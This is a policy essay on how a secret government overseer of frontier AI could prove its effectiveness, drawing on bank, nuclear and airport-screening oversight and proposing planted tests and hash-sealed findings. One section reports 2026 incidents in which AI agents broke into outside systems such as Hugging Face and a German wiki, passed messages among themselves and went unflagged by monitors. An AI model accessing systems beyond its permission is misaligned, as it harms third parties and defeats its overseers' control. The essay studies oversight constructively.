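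A second Pew survey, covering 25 countries, asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 44 per cent said yes and 47 per cent said no. About 54 per cent of Republicans said yes, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so many people may have answered based on their opinion of the president.

These surveys all predate the June 2026 executive order, so they measure trust in the government generally, not in the secret review. They suggest that an overseer would start with plenty of support for its purpose and much less for the people running it. When Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety, roughly seven in ten people chose independent experts, and far fewer chose the government.

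## What happens to an overseer when its failure comes out after the harm

Americans who already doubt that their government can regulate AI well may first hear of a secret overseer when it fails. Serious failures tend to come out because somebody gets hurt, while successes stay secret unless officials release them. The public record therefore consists mostly of failures, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how many dangerous cases the overseer faced.

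Suppose every success stays secret and every failure becomes public:

| Dangerous cases | Cases the overseer stopped | Share stopped | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99% | No successes, 1 failure |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | No successes, 1 failure |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | No successes, 50 failures |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 99% | No successes, 50 failures |

An overseer with one known failure may be excellent or no better than chance, and so may an overseer with 50. A newspaper that ranked overseers by their number of known failures could easily put the best overseer last because that overseer worked in the most dangerous conditions.

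Some failures never come out, because nobody notices the harm or traces it to a model the overseer had cleared. Officials may also release a few successes, as the NSA did with its 54 cases, but these don't help much if readers can't tell how officials chose them.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who learn of a failure judge the decision behind it already knowing how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, an error called hindsight bias. Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know what the odds were at the time. Baron and Hershey isolated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by telling people the odds.

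In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor operated on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students read two versions of the case that differed only in whether the man survived. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

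Every student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the experiment probably understated the bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias. The experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people and also found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

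In another of the 1988 experiments, forty people judged a man who could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if officials block an AI model and a foreign company then releases a similar one without any disaster, people will probably think less of the officials, even if blocking it was sensible on the evidence they had.

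But judging by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead people about it. The public is in that position with a confidential overseer. Unlike a surgeon, who can show a dead patient's family that the operation had an 8 per cent risk of death, the overseer's testers can't show anyone the odds they faced. People can therefore reasonably take a disaster as a sign that the testers decided badly, though how far it should lower confidence depends on how often an effective overseer would suffer one too. The overseer could open its files afterwards, but people would then be judging its decisions already knowing how they turned out.

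### Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors open their files

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank in confidence, and seven weeks after the collapse it published a 118-page report on that supervision. The report included more than two dozen confidential documents, such as supervisory letters and examination results, according to a summary by CCUL, a credit-union trade group. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal warnings about problems it had not yet fixed), about three times the average for similar banks.

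The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers first. But it also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, which contributed to its failure, but they issued no formal finding about this until November 2022. An enforcement action that the Fed began preparing in August 2022 was still unfinished when the bank failed, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, as reported in *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

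In hindsight, it is easy to read too much into the 31 findings and see them all as ignored warnings. The Fed opened this bank's files because the bank had failed, and it did not publish the files of banks that had many findings and survived. Baron and Hershey note that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. The comparison with similar banks shows that this one was unusual, but not how often banks with 31 findings fail.

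The Fed's candour had limits too. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* calls the report "unflinching" about the Fed's own failures, but notes that it blamed a 2018 loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks rather than inflation or the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Michael Barr, who led the review, had been in charge of supervision only since July 2022, so many of the mistakes he described were made under his predecessor. The Fed's inspector general reviewed the failure separately, and its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, that examiners assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators.

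The reforms that followed did not all last. Barr wanted supervisors to act faster and more forcefully. Michelle Bowman took over from him in June 2025, and that November the Fed told examiners, in new principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The public can debate these changes because it has seen the documents. Supporters can cite Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote plenty of findings while an ordinary financial risk grew. Critics can reply that the bank needed more pressure from its supervisors, and that a smaller staff is unlikely to provide it.

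### The regulators that Japan and the United States abolished

The Fed kept its role, but Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. A tsunami had cut the power that cooled the reactors, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

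In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity, but they did not make TEPCO prepare for one. TEPCO gave the nuclear safety agency an estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami, well above the level of the site, only four days before the tsunami struck.

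Secrecy also played a part. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators confidentially ordered American plants to prepare to keep reactors cool even if an attack destroyed much of a site. They told the Japanese agency about these measures, but the agency did not tell Japanese plant operators. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if the agency had passed the measures on and TEPCO had acted on them.

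Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the industry ministry and broadcasts its meetings. In 2024 the new authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first such refusal under the post-accident rules. The refusal is decent evidence that replacing the regulator changed something, because a regulator that deferred to the industry would probably have approved the restart.

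The American case is less encouraging. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in the country's history. The Minerals Management Service inspected oil companies' rigs, but it also leased them drilling sites and collected billions of dollars a year from them. Within a month, while oil was still flowing from the well, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into three. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

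| Overseer | Interests before the failure | What it disclosed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve bank supervisors | No duty to promote the banks, though Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed | Its own critical report and confidential files, within seven weeks | Survived; changed its methods, then changed them again |
| Japan's nuclear safety agency | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Much of the evidence against it came from outside inquiries | Replaced after 18 months |
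| US Minerals Management Service | Earned money for the government from the drilling it inspected | Much of the evidence against it came from outside inquiries | Broken up, starting within a month |

Neither candour nor the size of the harm explains this pattern well. The two abolished regulators had presided over the larger disasters, but the CIA and the FBI both survived their failure to prevent the attacks of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. Instead of abolishing either agency, Congress put a new director above the intelligence agencies. The Fed was the most candid of the three regulators, and candour may have helped it. But the Fed also risked little by being candid, because hardly anyone was proposing to abolish it.

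Prior independence fits these cases better. Both abolished regulators had a conflict of interest that was easy to understand, and separating the conflicting jobs was an obvious remedy. How easily each regulator could be abolished probably mattered too. An interior secretary had created the Minerals Management Service by order in 1982, and another could break it up the same way, whereas stripping the Fed of its supervisory role would take an act of Congress. Three regulators are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that investigators in a public inquiry are likely to ask whose interests an overseer served before they ask how many disasters it stopped.

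The US review of frontier AI is vulnerable to this problem. Executive Order 14409 has both "innovation" and "security" in its title, and the White House office that helps manage the testing centre also promotes the industry. No statute protects the testing centre as a regulator, and it would be far easier to abolish than the NSA, so after a disaster it might be blamed for a decision the NSA made.

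### A central bank with only its results to point to

The Fed's supervisors had an act of Congress behind them when their results were poor. *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* (Scharpf 2012) describes the European Central Bank as having much less to fall back on. Changing the bank's mandate takes a treaty amendment that every member state has to ratify, so voters had no realistic way to correct it, and its authority over monetary policy depended on the belief that its independence served everyone's interests.

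Scharpf thinks that belief was wrong. The bank set one interest rate for very different economies. The rate was too high for Germany, which had a long slump in the early 2000s, and too low for countries such as Spain and Ireland, where cheap credit fed property bubbles. The bank had complied perfectly with its mandate to keep prices stable, and Scharpf blames the theory behind the mandate.

An AI overseer could fail in the same way. Its testers might measure cyber capabilities accurately for years and meet every target in their instructions, but a disaster could still come from a kind of risk nobody had told them to measure.

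At first voters punished their own governments for the harm done by badly chosen interest rates, which those governments had not set, because the effects of interest rates are indirect. That changed after 2010, when European institutions and creditor governments demanded spending cuts in return for rescue loans. In May 2011 every party with a chance of governing Portugal had to promise to carry out the loan conditions, whoever won the election. Citizens could now see who was making the decisions but could not vote them out. Scharpf concludes that after two years of failed rescues, the European institutions' appeals to good results had lost most of their plausibility, and that these institutions had no electoral mandate strong enough to justify their power instead.

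He was writing in July 2012, and the bank has since done better than his essay might suggest. Later that month its president promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs fell, no country left, and in 2014 the bank took on supervision of the eurozone's largest commercial banks. So an institution can lose much of its justification and still keep its powers, particularly if it is hard to replace. That should worry citizens, because if a secret overseer failed badly and could not be removed, they would have to keep depending on it without a good reason to trust it.

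### How the AI breaches of 2026 became public

Some AI failures have already come to light late, though with little known damage so far. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got into outside computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them.

| Breach | When it happened | How it became public | What overseers are known to have heard |
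|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | July | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July | No earlier warning known; the White House was monitoring by 23 July |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | No earlier warning known; the European Commission was in talks by 31 July |
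| OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | OpenAI reported it to the European Commission, on a date neither has disclosed |

Meta disclosed a similar case within days of OpenAI's, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic revealed a fourth in September.

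A victim, a developer and outside researchers discovered the three cases in the table, and no government overseer is known to have found any of them first. The overseers may still have known something. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) describes the White House's position two days after OpenAI's announcement, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published account mentions telling a government body beforehand, but a company might leave out a confidential call to the NSA. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the problem with dozens of regulators around the world, PYMNTS reported.

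The companies may not have had to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that state incident-reporting laws covered the Hugging Face breach, and a California official later said it "did not meet the threshold" in his state's law, according to Mission Local. The European Union's AI Act, if it applies to the wiki takeover, requires a report without undue delay. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI's leaders knew about the takeover weeks before they spoke publicly. The Commission won't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it was late.

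OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents behaving in forbidden ways in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but that the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was. A government overseer that relied on those managers would have learned nothing useful from them. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the test is somewhat biased in the monitor's favour.

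Publicity did some good. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found all three of its incidents, the oldest from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI had told only a secret overseer, Anthropic might have kept testing the same way, unless the overseer had passed on the warning.

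Anthropic also published a total. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them. A reader can therefore see that the problem was rare, which the three incidents alone would not have shown. (The total counts all the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, most of which were probably never dangerous, so it doesn't measure how well Anthropic prevents harm.)

It would be unfair to count the Hugging Face breach as a plain failure of the US review, because the order covers access to models before their release, and the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The voluntary framework was also not finished until August. But a review that looks at models shortly before launch can miss dangers that arise months earlier inside the developer's network. Outsiders cannot check whether officials have since changed the framework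 to deal with this.

### Harms that would leave nobody to hold an inquiry

Every reform in these cases depended on an inquiry that had evidence left to examine. The Fed still had its files. The Diet's commission interviewed more than 1,100 people. American investigators raised the rig's safety valve from the sea floor to find out why it had not closed the well. Evidence can disappear even in a small case. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt an affected system in early July, they wiped the messages that the agents had left for each other before the company understood what they meant.

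A much larger AI disaster might destroy the logs, laboratories and courts needed for an inquiry, or leave no one alive to hold one. A government that survived a long collapse of its power grid would have more urgent work than an inquiry, and it might classify whatever it learned if it blamed a foreign attacker.

Japan could build a better nuclear regulator after Fukushima because it still had other reactors to regulate and people to regulate them. An AI overseer can't count on such a second chance after the worst harms, so it would have to learn from events that did little damage, like the forbidden behaviour OpenAI's staff noticed in late May. It can do that only if somebody reports those events while they still look unimportant.

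## Measures of performance that a secret overseer can publish

An overseer could publish stand-ins for the results the public can't see. These could include counts of near misses (small failures it found before they grew), counts of decisions, scores on planted tests, findings that it seals now and opens later, and files that open automatically after a few years. Each is useful only if an ineffective or dishonest overseer would struggle to produce the same evidence, and if publishing it doesn't help attackers much.

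### Counts of decisions

The simplest figures are how many models the overseer examined and how many it delayed, changed or refused. The second number means little without the first, since an overseer that refuses four of five models is very different from one that refuses four of 400. Where review is voluntary, as in the United States, the public also needs the number of qualifying models that companies never submitted.

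The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already publishes such counts about work that is largely secret. Its inspectors check whether nuclear plants could fight off saboteurs, and the law requires a yearly report to Congress in both classified and unclassified form. The public version of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 inspections in 2025 and 64 findings, two of which led to tougher enforcement. The details are in a separate, nonpublic document.

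The report also shows how hard a count is to interpret. Findings fell by 48 per cent from 2024. The NRC attributes this largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to a change in how it inspects. Since June 2025 its inspectors have generally checked only the minimum number of items that procedures require, and a government shutdown that autumn stopped routine inspections for six weeks. So the plants may have become more secure, or the inspectors may have checked less thoroughly. Because the NRC publishes totals, readers can calculate that findings per inspection fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, so the shutdown can't be the whole explanation.

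An AI overseer's counts would be just as ambiguous. A useless overseer could delay every fifth model at random and report many delays, and a dishonest one could ask for trivial changes and count each of them. Counts show how often an overseer uses its power, which people need to know before they consent to it, but they don't measure how well it uses that power.

Publishing these measures carries a small security risk. Only a handful of developers build frontier models, so if the overseer reported one refusal in a month when one company postponed a launch, anyone could infer which company had been refused. Yearly totals would mostly avoid this, especially if they were published after the models were released. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts the information that the British and American testing institutes could share with their foreign counterparts,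 and treats test results as much more sensitive before a model's release than after it. The public is a wider audience than a few allied institutes, but timing should matter in the same way.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

The NRC also publishes near misses and assesses how serious each one was. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that could have been a step towards core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. Plant operators must report certain faults and incidents, and NRC staff pick out the ones that might qualify.

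They then calculate a probability. If something has gone wrong at a plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, they estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage, given which backups were working. If a piece of safety equipment was broken but nothing happened, they estimate how much that raised the chance of core damage while it was out of order. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets these thresholds:

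| Chance of core damage, or increase in that chance | What the NRC calls the event |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The lowest threshold is higher for incidents at some plants. When a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024, the reactor shut down automatically, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. The incident did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold for incidents is 18 in a million.

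Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. NRC staff analysed 24 of the events and found nine precursors. They found a tenth, a failed emergency generator, through an inspection, although the operator had issued no event report about it. Over ten years they counted 74 precursors, and just two of these, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. A simple count would have given each of those two the same weight as a leaking gasket on a generator. (An earlier ten-year tally by the NRC stood at 138, and the latest "significant" precursor at that time was from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.)

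Weighting near misses by their chance of becoming a catastrophe can show how dangerous a year was even when no catastrophe happened. Suppose an AI overseer records 50 near misses that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and one that had a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year was about 14 per cent, mostly because of the 1 in 10 event.

But the NRC has a detailed model of each plant, which shows what combinations of pumps and generators have to fail before the fuel is damaged. Nobody has anything as good for an AI catastrophe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, said the institute had only started to map the paths from a model's abilities to real harm. An AI overseer's probabilities would therefore be largely guesswork, and a dishonest overseer could guess low. An overseer might do better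 to report how many independent safeguards were still working when the event ended. An event in which a model got past everything except the last firewall would then rank as more serious than one in which the model failed at the first barrier.

The public also learns more from near misses about the industry than about its overseer. Hunter seems too quick to take the lack of a significant upward trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. Good operators could produce the same flat trend under a poor regulator, and with only 74 events in ten years, a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed. In the same report, Hunter counts 16 precursors involving emergency generators in the past three years, which equals the programme's record.

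If officials or newspapers treat a high count of near misses as a disgrace, companies will report fewer of them. It is therefore more useful to publish who found each near miss first. No government overseer is known to have been the first to find any of the three AI breaches described earlier, and an overseer that regularly found problems first could point to that as a success.

### Incident reports in California and the European Union

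California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, will soon produce some published figures. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also takes reports from the public. Large developers use it to submit summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, by default every three months.

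The individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the office to produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, the first due on 1 January 2027. The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It won't identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025). It may not cover many incidents either, since a state official has said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold.

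The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive reports of serious incidents. The amendment also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those in Annex III, until December 2027 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), so reports about those systems may be scarce before then. It is less clear what the public will see, and the Commission hasn't even said when it received OpenAI's report about the German wiki.

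| Scheme | What operators report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Specified faults and incidents, most of them harmless | A searchable database of every precursor, with the final analyses |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Anonymised yearly totals, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | So far, mainly what companies and journalists disclose |

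The nuclear industry hardly ever has an accident, but its reporting scheme receives 165 reports a year because it covers faults that did no damage. A scheme with a reporting threshold of "critical" or "serious" will miss much of what an overseer could learn from.

### Planted tests

A planted test measures the overseer's own skill. An outside team mixes models it knows to be dangerous with the real submissions and counts how many of them the overseer's testers catch. For instance, the team might train a model to write attack code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, then submit it without mentioning the phrase.

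If testers catch 57 of the 60 models planted to test them, their catch rate is 95 per cent. Because of chance, the true rate might be anywhere from about 86 to 99 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Testers who really caught only 80 per cent of such models would do this well about once in a thousand attempts. A planted test might give this much assurance in weeks, while a record of years without incidents would take decades to do so.

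The team has to plant harmless models too, because an overseer that flagged every model would catch all 60 dangerous ones. Suppose that the testers wrongly flag 6 out of 60 harmless models and that one real model in 20 is dangerous. Out of 2,000 real models, they would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 190 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Only a third of the flagged models would be dangerous, so a company asked to delay its model could fairly demand a second test. A pass would be much more reliable, since only five of the 1,715 models that passed would be dangerous.

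How long this takes depends on how thorough the tests are. The AI Security Institute has described light, automated tests that take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and deep tests with human experts that take several weeks. An overseer could run light tests on 60 models at the same time. Sixty deep tests might occupy a small office for years, so the overseer might run only 20 and accept a less precise estimate. Catching 19 out of 20 is also a 95 per cent catch rate, but the true rate could then be as low as 75 per cent.

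Planted models would also be hard to hide if a national overseer sees only a few dozen real ones a year. Somebody outside the testing team would have to remove the developer's name and other clues to its origin from every submission. Even then, the testers would see dangerous models far more often than usual during the trial, and people tend to be better at spotting things they see often.

The NRC publishes the results of a similar exercise. Mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment at a nuclear plant to damage the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop them. In 2025 the guards' response was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC doesn't tell the public how the attackers got through. The guards know about the exercise in advance of the mock attack, because the plant fields a separate team for it while the normal force keeps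 watch. The score therefore measures how well guards perform when they expect an attack. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after 2028 and only observe ones that each plant runs itself. Experience at American airports suggests that this is a mistake.

### What covert tests found at American airports

In 2015, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, its inspector general's office, got fake explosives and other banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners worked mostly for the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Federal Times' *DHS watchdog smuggled fake bombs past TSA screeners* (2015) attributed the figures, which ABC News had revealed, to officials familiar with the classified report.

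Three catches in 70 tests is a rate of about 4 per cent. Bad luck can't explain it away, because the true rate was very probably below 12 per cent. The tests revealed a weakness that the record of attacks had not, because no terrorist had brought down an airliner leaving an American airport in the almost fourteen years since September 2001.

In *TSA*, Inspector General Roth (2015) told Congress that the investigators were auditors with no special training, and that the results were consistent across eight airports. He blamed the equipment, the procedures and human error.

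On 1 June the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, moved the TSA's acting head to another job and ordered retraining, but he would not confirm the leaked figure because the results were classified (GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015)). According to Roth, within 24 hours of getting the preliminary results Johnson had summoned the agency's leaders and demanded a plan, so he did not need the leak to make him act. But Roth (2015) also noted in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* that the watchdog had carried out eight covert audits of screening since 2004, and had found no improvement in the screening of checked bags between 2009 and 2014 despite more than $500 million of spending. Publicity probably helped, though the 2015 results may have been worse than the earlier ones, which remain secret.

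Improvement was slow afterwards. Investigators tested again in 2017, and *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said a failure rate of 80 per cent was "in the ballpark". Two years later the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that covert tests were still revealing "persistent and troubling problems".

The TSA also tested itself, and those scores looked better. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared thousands of tests run by local airport staff with tests run by headquarters and found that local staff reported higher detection rates at checkpoints. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener said his colleagues often recognised a test because officials always hid the fake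 weapon in the same bag. According to GAO, the TSA had already concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its testing programmes probably overstated performance, but it was still sending the local figures to the White House budget office every quarter.

One TSA office ran much better tests. It picked airports at random, warned the local director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left before word could spread. It also wrote down beforehand which results it would throw out, so nobody could discard embarrassing ones later. An AI overseer's outside testers could copy nearly all of this.

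A test achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. By September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses that this office had submitted since 2015, and had sometimes taken seven months to decide who should fix one. GAO reported that the TSA later set deadlines. In 2025 secrecy also made it harder to act on findings. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had classified a key finding from new covert tests as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them a TSA leader. The watchdog was checking whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, after the government began letting passengers keep their shoes on. Nearly five months after its final report, it had received no formal response. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had told lawmakers under oath that all the recommendations were in place, but the watchdog said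 it had received no evidence of this.

A bad score is also more dangerous to publish than a good one. News that screeners miss 95 per cent of bombs might encourage a bomber, while a miss rate of 5 per cent might deter one. An overseer therefore has a legitimate reason to hide the scores that embarrass it. The best solution is probably for the overseer to promise, before the test, to publish the score whatever it is, after a fixed period for repairs, such as six months.

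### Findings sealed now and opened later

An overseer can also prove in 2029 what it knew in 2027 without revealing it in 2027. It needs a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, known as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. (Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and unscrambled it two years later.)

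The procedure has three steps:

1. The testers write their finding on a standard form and add a long random number. Without the number, an outsider could guess "Model X failed", run the guess through the formula and see whether the fingerprint matched.
2. The overseer publishes the fingerprint, with the date.
3. On a date fixed in advance, it publishes the form and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint.

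Publishing fingerprints of sealed findings works only if the overseer later opens every finding. Suppose an overseer that has learned nothing seals two findings for each of ten models, one calling the model dangerous and the other calling it safe, and publishes all 20 fingerprints. Two years later it opens only the ten findings that turned out to be right. Each matches its fingerprint, so the overseer appears to have been right ten times out of ten. If it had to open all 20, the public would see that it had sealed contradictory findings for every model.

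The overseer should therefore seal one numbered finding for each model and open all of them on the fixed date. The public should count any finding that stays closed as wrong. Each company could get a receipt with its model's number, so that the overseer couldn't quietly leave a model off the list. Each finding also has to include specifics, such as the type of danger, how severe it is and what the overseer asked the company to do. Otherwise the overseer could write that a model "may be open to misuse" and always be right.

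Before the opening date, the fingerprints reveal only how many findings there are and when the overseer made them. A sudden burst of fingerprints might hint at a discovery, but the overseer could publish the same number every week, adding blanks as needed and opening them later like the others.

A dishonest overseer might defeat this scheme by preparing two files with the same fingerprint and deciding later which one to open. Researchers produced two such files in 2017 using an older hash function, SHA-1. Nobody is publicly known to have done this with the widely used SHA-256, but the NSA, which also breaks codes, designed that function. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a second fingerprint, made with a function that somebody else designed.

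Sealed findings are good evidence of who knew what and when. If officials had sealed their plans for the encryption problem in the summer of 2026, the public could eventually see whether they were already preparing December's advice. Sealed findings are weaker evidence about models that were never released, because nobody learns whether a finding of "dangerous" was right.

### Files that open automatically

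With automatic declassification, the overseer's files become public after a set time unless someone makes a case for keeping them secret. The US government does this with most historically valuable records after 25 years. That is much too slow for AI, because a model can be obsolete in a year and the officials who approved it may have retired long before the files open.

A publication delay of two or three years might be about right. It has to be long enough for companies to repair the flaws, and short enough that voters can still hold the people responsible to account. Preparing a public version needn't take long. The GAO finished its classified report on airport tests in January 2019 and published an edited version less than three months later, although it had to leave out the detection rates.

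Some secrets would have to be kept for longer, such as a weakness in equipment that nobody can upgrade. But exceptions can easily become so common that the rule has little effect. The 132 pages about the US framework, for example, are mostly blacked out. An outside checker could approve each exception, which would lapse after a year unless the checker renewed it, and the overseer could publish the number of exceptions.

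A useless overseer would find it hard to fake a whole archive, especially since the companies would have their own copies of the correspondence. It is easier for dishonest officials who know that their files will be opened to stop writing things down. Declassification also poses the greatest security risk of these measures because it reveals methods as well as results, and an attacker may learn something from an old method even after the flaw it found is gone.

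### Which figures are hardest to fake

The measures are in order here, with the best evidence first:

| Measure | Could a useless overseer produce the same figures? | How a dishonest one might cheat | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests run by outsiders | Hardly ever | By getting advance warning or easy cases | Moderate; higher if the score is bad |
| Sealed findings, all opened on a fixed date | Rarely, if the findings are specific | By sealing vague findings | Almost none until they open |
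| Automatic declassification | Rarely | By writing little down or claiming exceptions | Highest |
| Weighted near misses | Yes, if the companies are careful | By guessing low probabilities | Low |
| Counts of decisions | Yes | By counting trivial changes | Low |

The easiest figures to publish are mostly the easiest to fake, but sealed findings are the exception. An overseer could start sealing its findings next week with a few lines of software, and the public would lose nothing if the overseer later turned out to be honest. The public would still have to wait years for the first results, so planted tests are better for anyone who wants to know soon whether the overseer does its job well.

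### Dangers that nobody thinks to plant

An outside team can plant only the dangers it can imagine, but the catastrophe people fear most could come from an ability that nobody has listed. If the team builds its cases from a catalogue of known attacks that the testers have also seen, a high score may show little more than that both are familiar with the catalogue.

This objection is serious, and testers themselves give it some support. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, and testers' skill may be just as uneven. It also wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get close to the most a determined attacker could draw out of a model. The makers of a planted model at least know what they put in it, whereas nobody knows what is in a real one.

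A single score can hide a poor catch rate for new dangers. Suppose 48 of the 60 planted models have familiar dangers and 12 have dangers the testers have never seen. The testers catch all 48 of the familiar ones but only nine of the new ones. The total is still 57 out of 60, but the catch rate for new dangers is 75 per cent, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. The overseer should publish the two scores separately, since the score for new dangers matters more.

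Each December, the outside team could also build test cases from dangers that came to light during the year and run them against the methods the testers were using in January. This would show how well those methods coped with dangers that were new at the time. Neither this measure nor any other published figure can help with dangers that nobody has found yet.

A bad score still counts against an overseer, even though the objection limits what a good score can prove. Screeners who miss 67 out of 70 ordinary fake bombs are unlikely to do better with a kind they have never seen.

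### A one-page annual report

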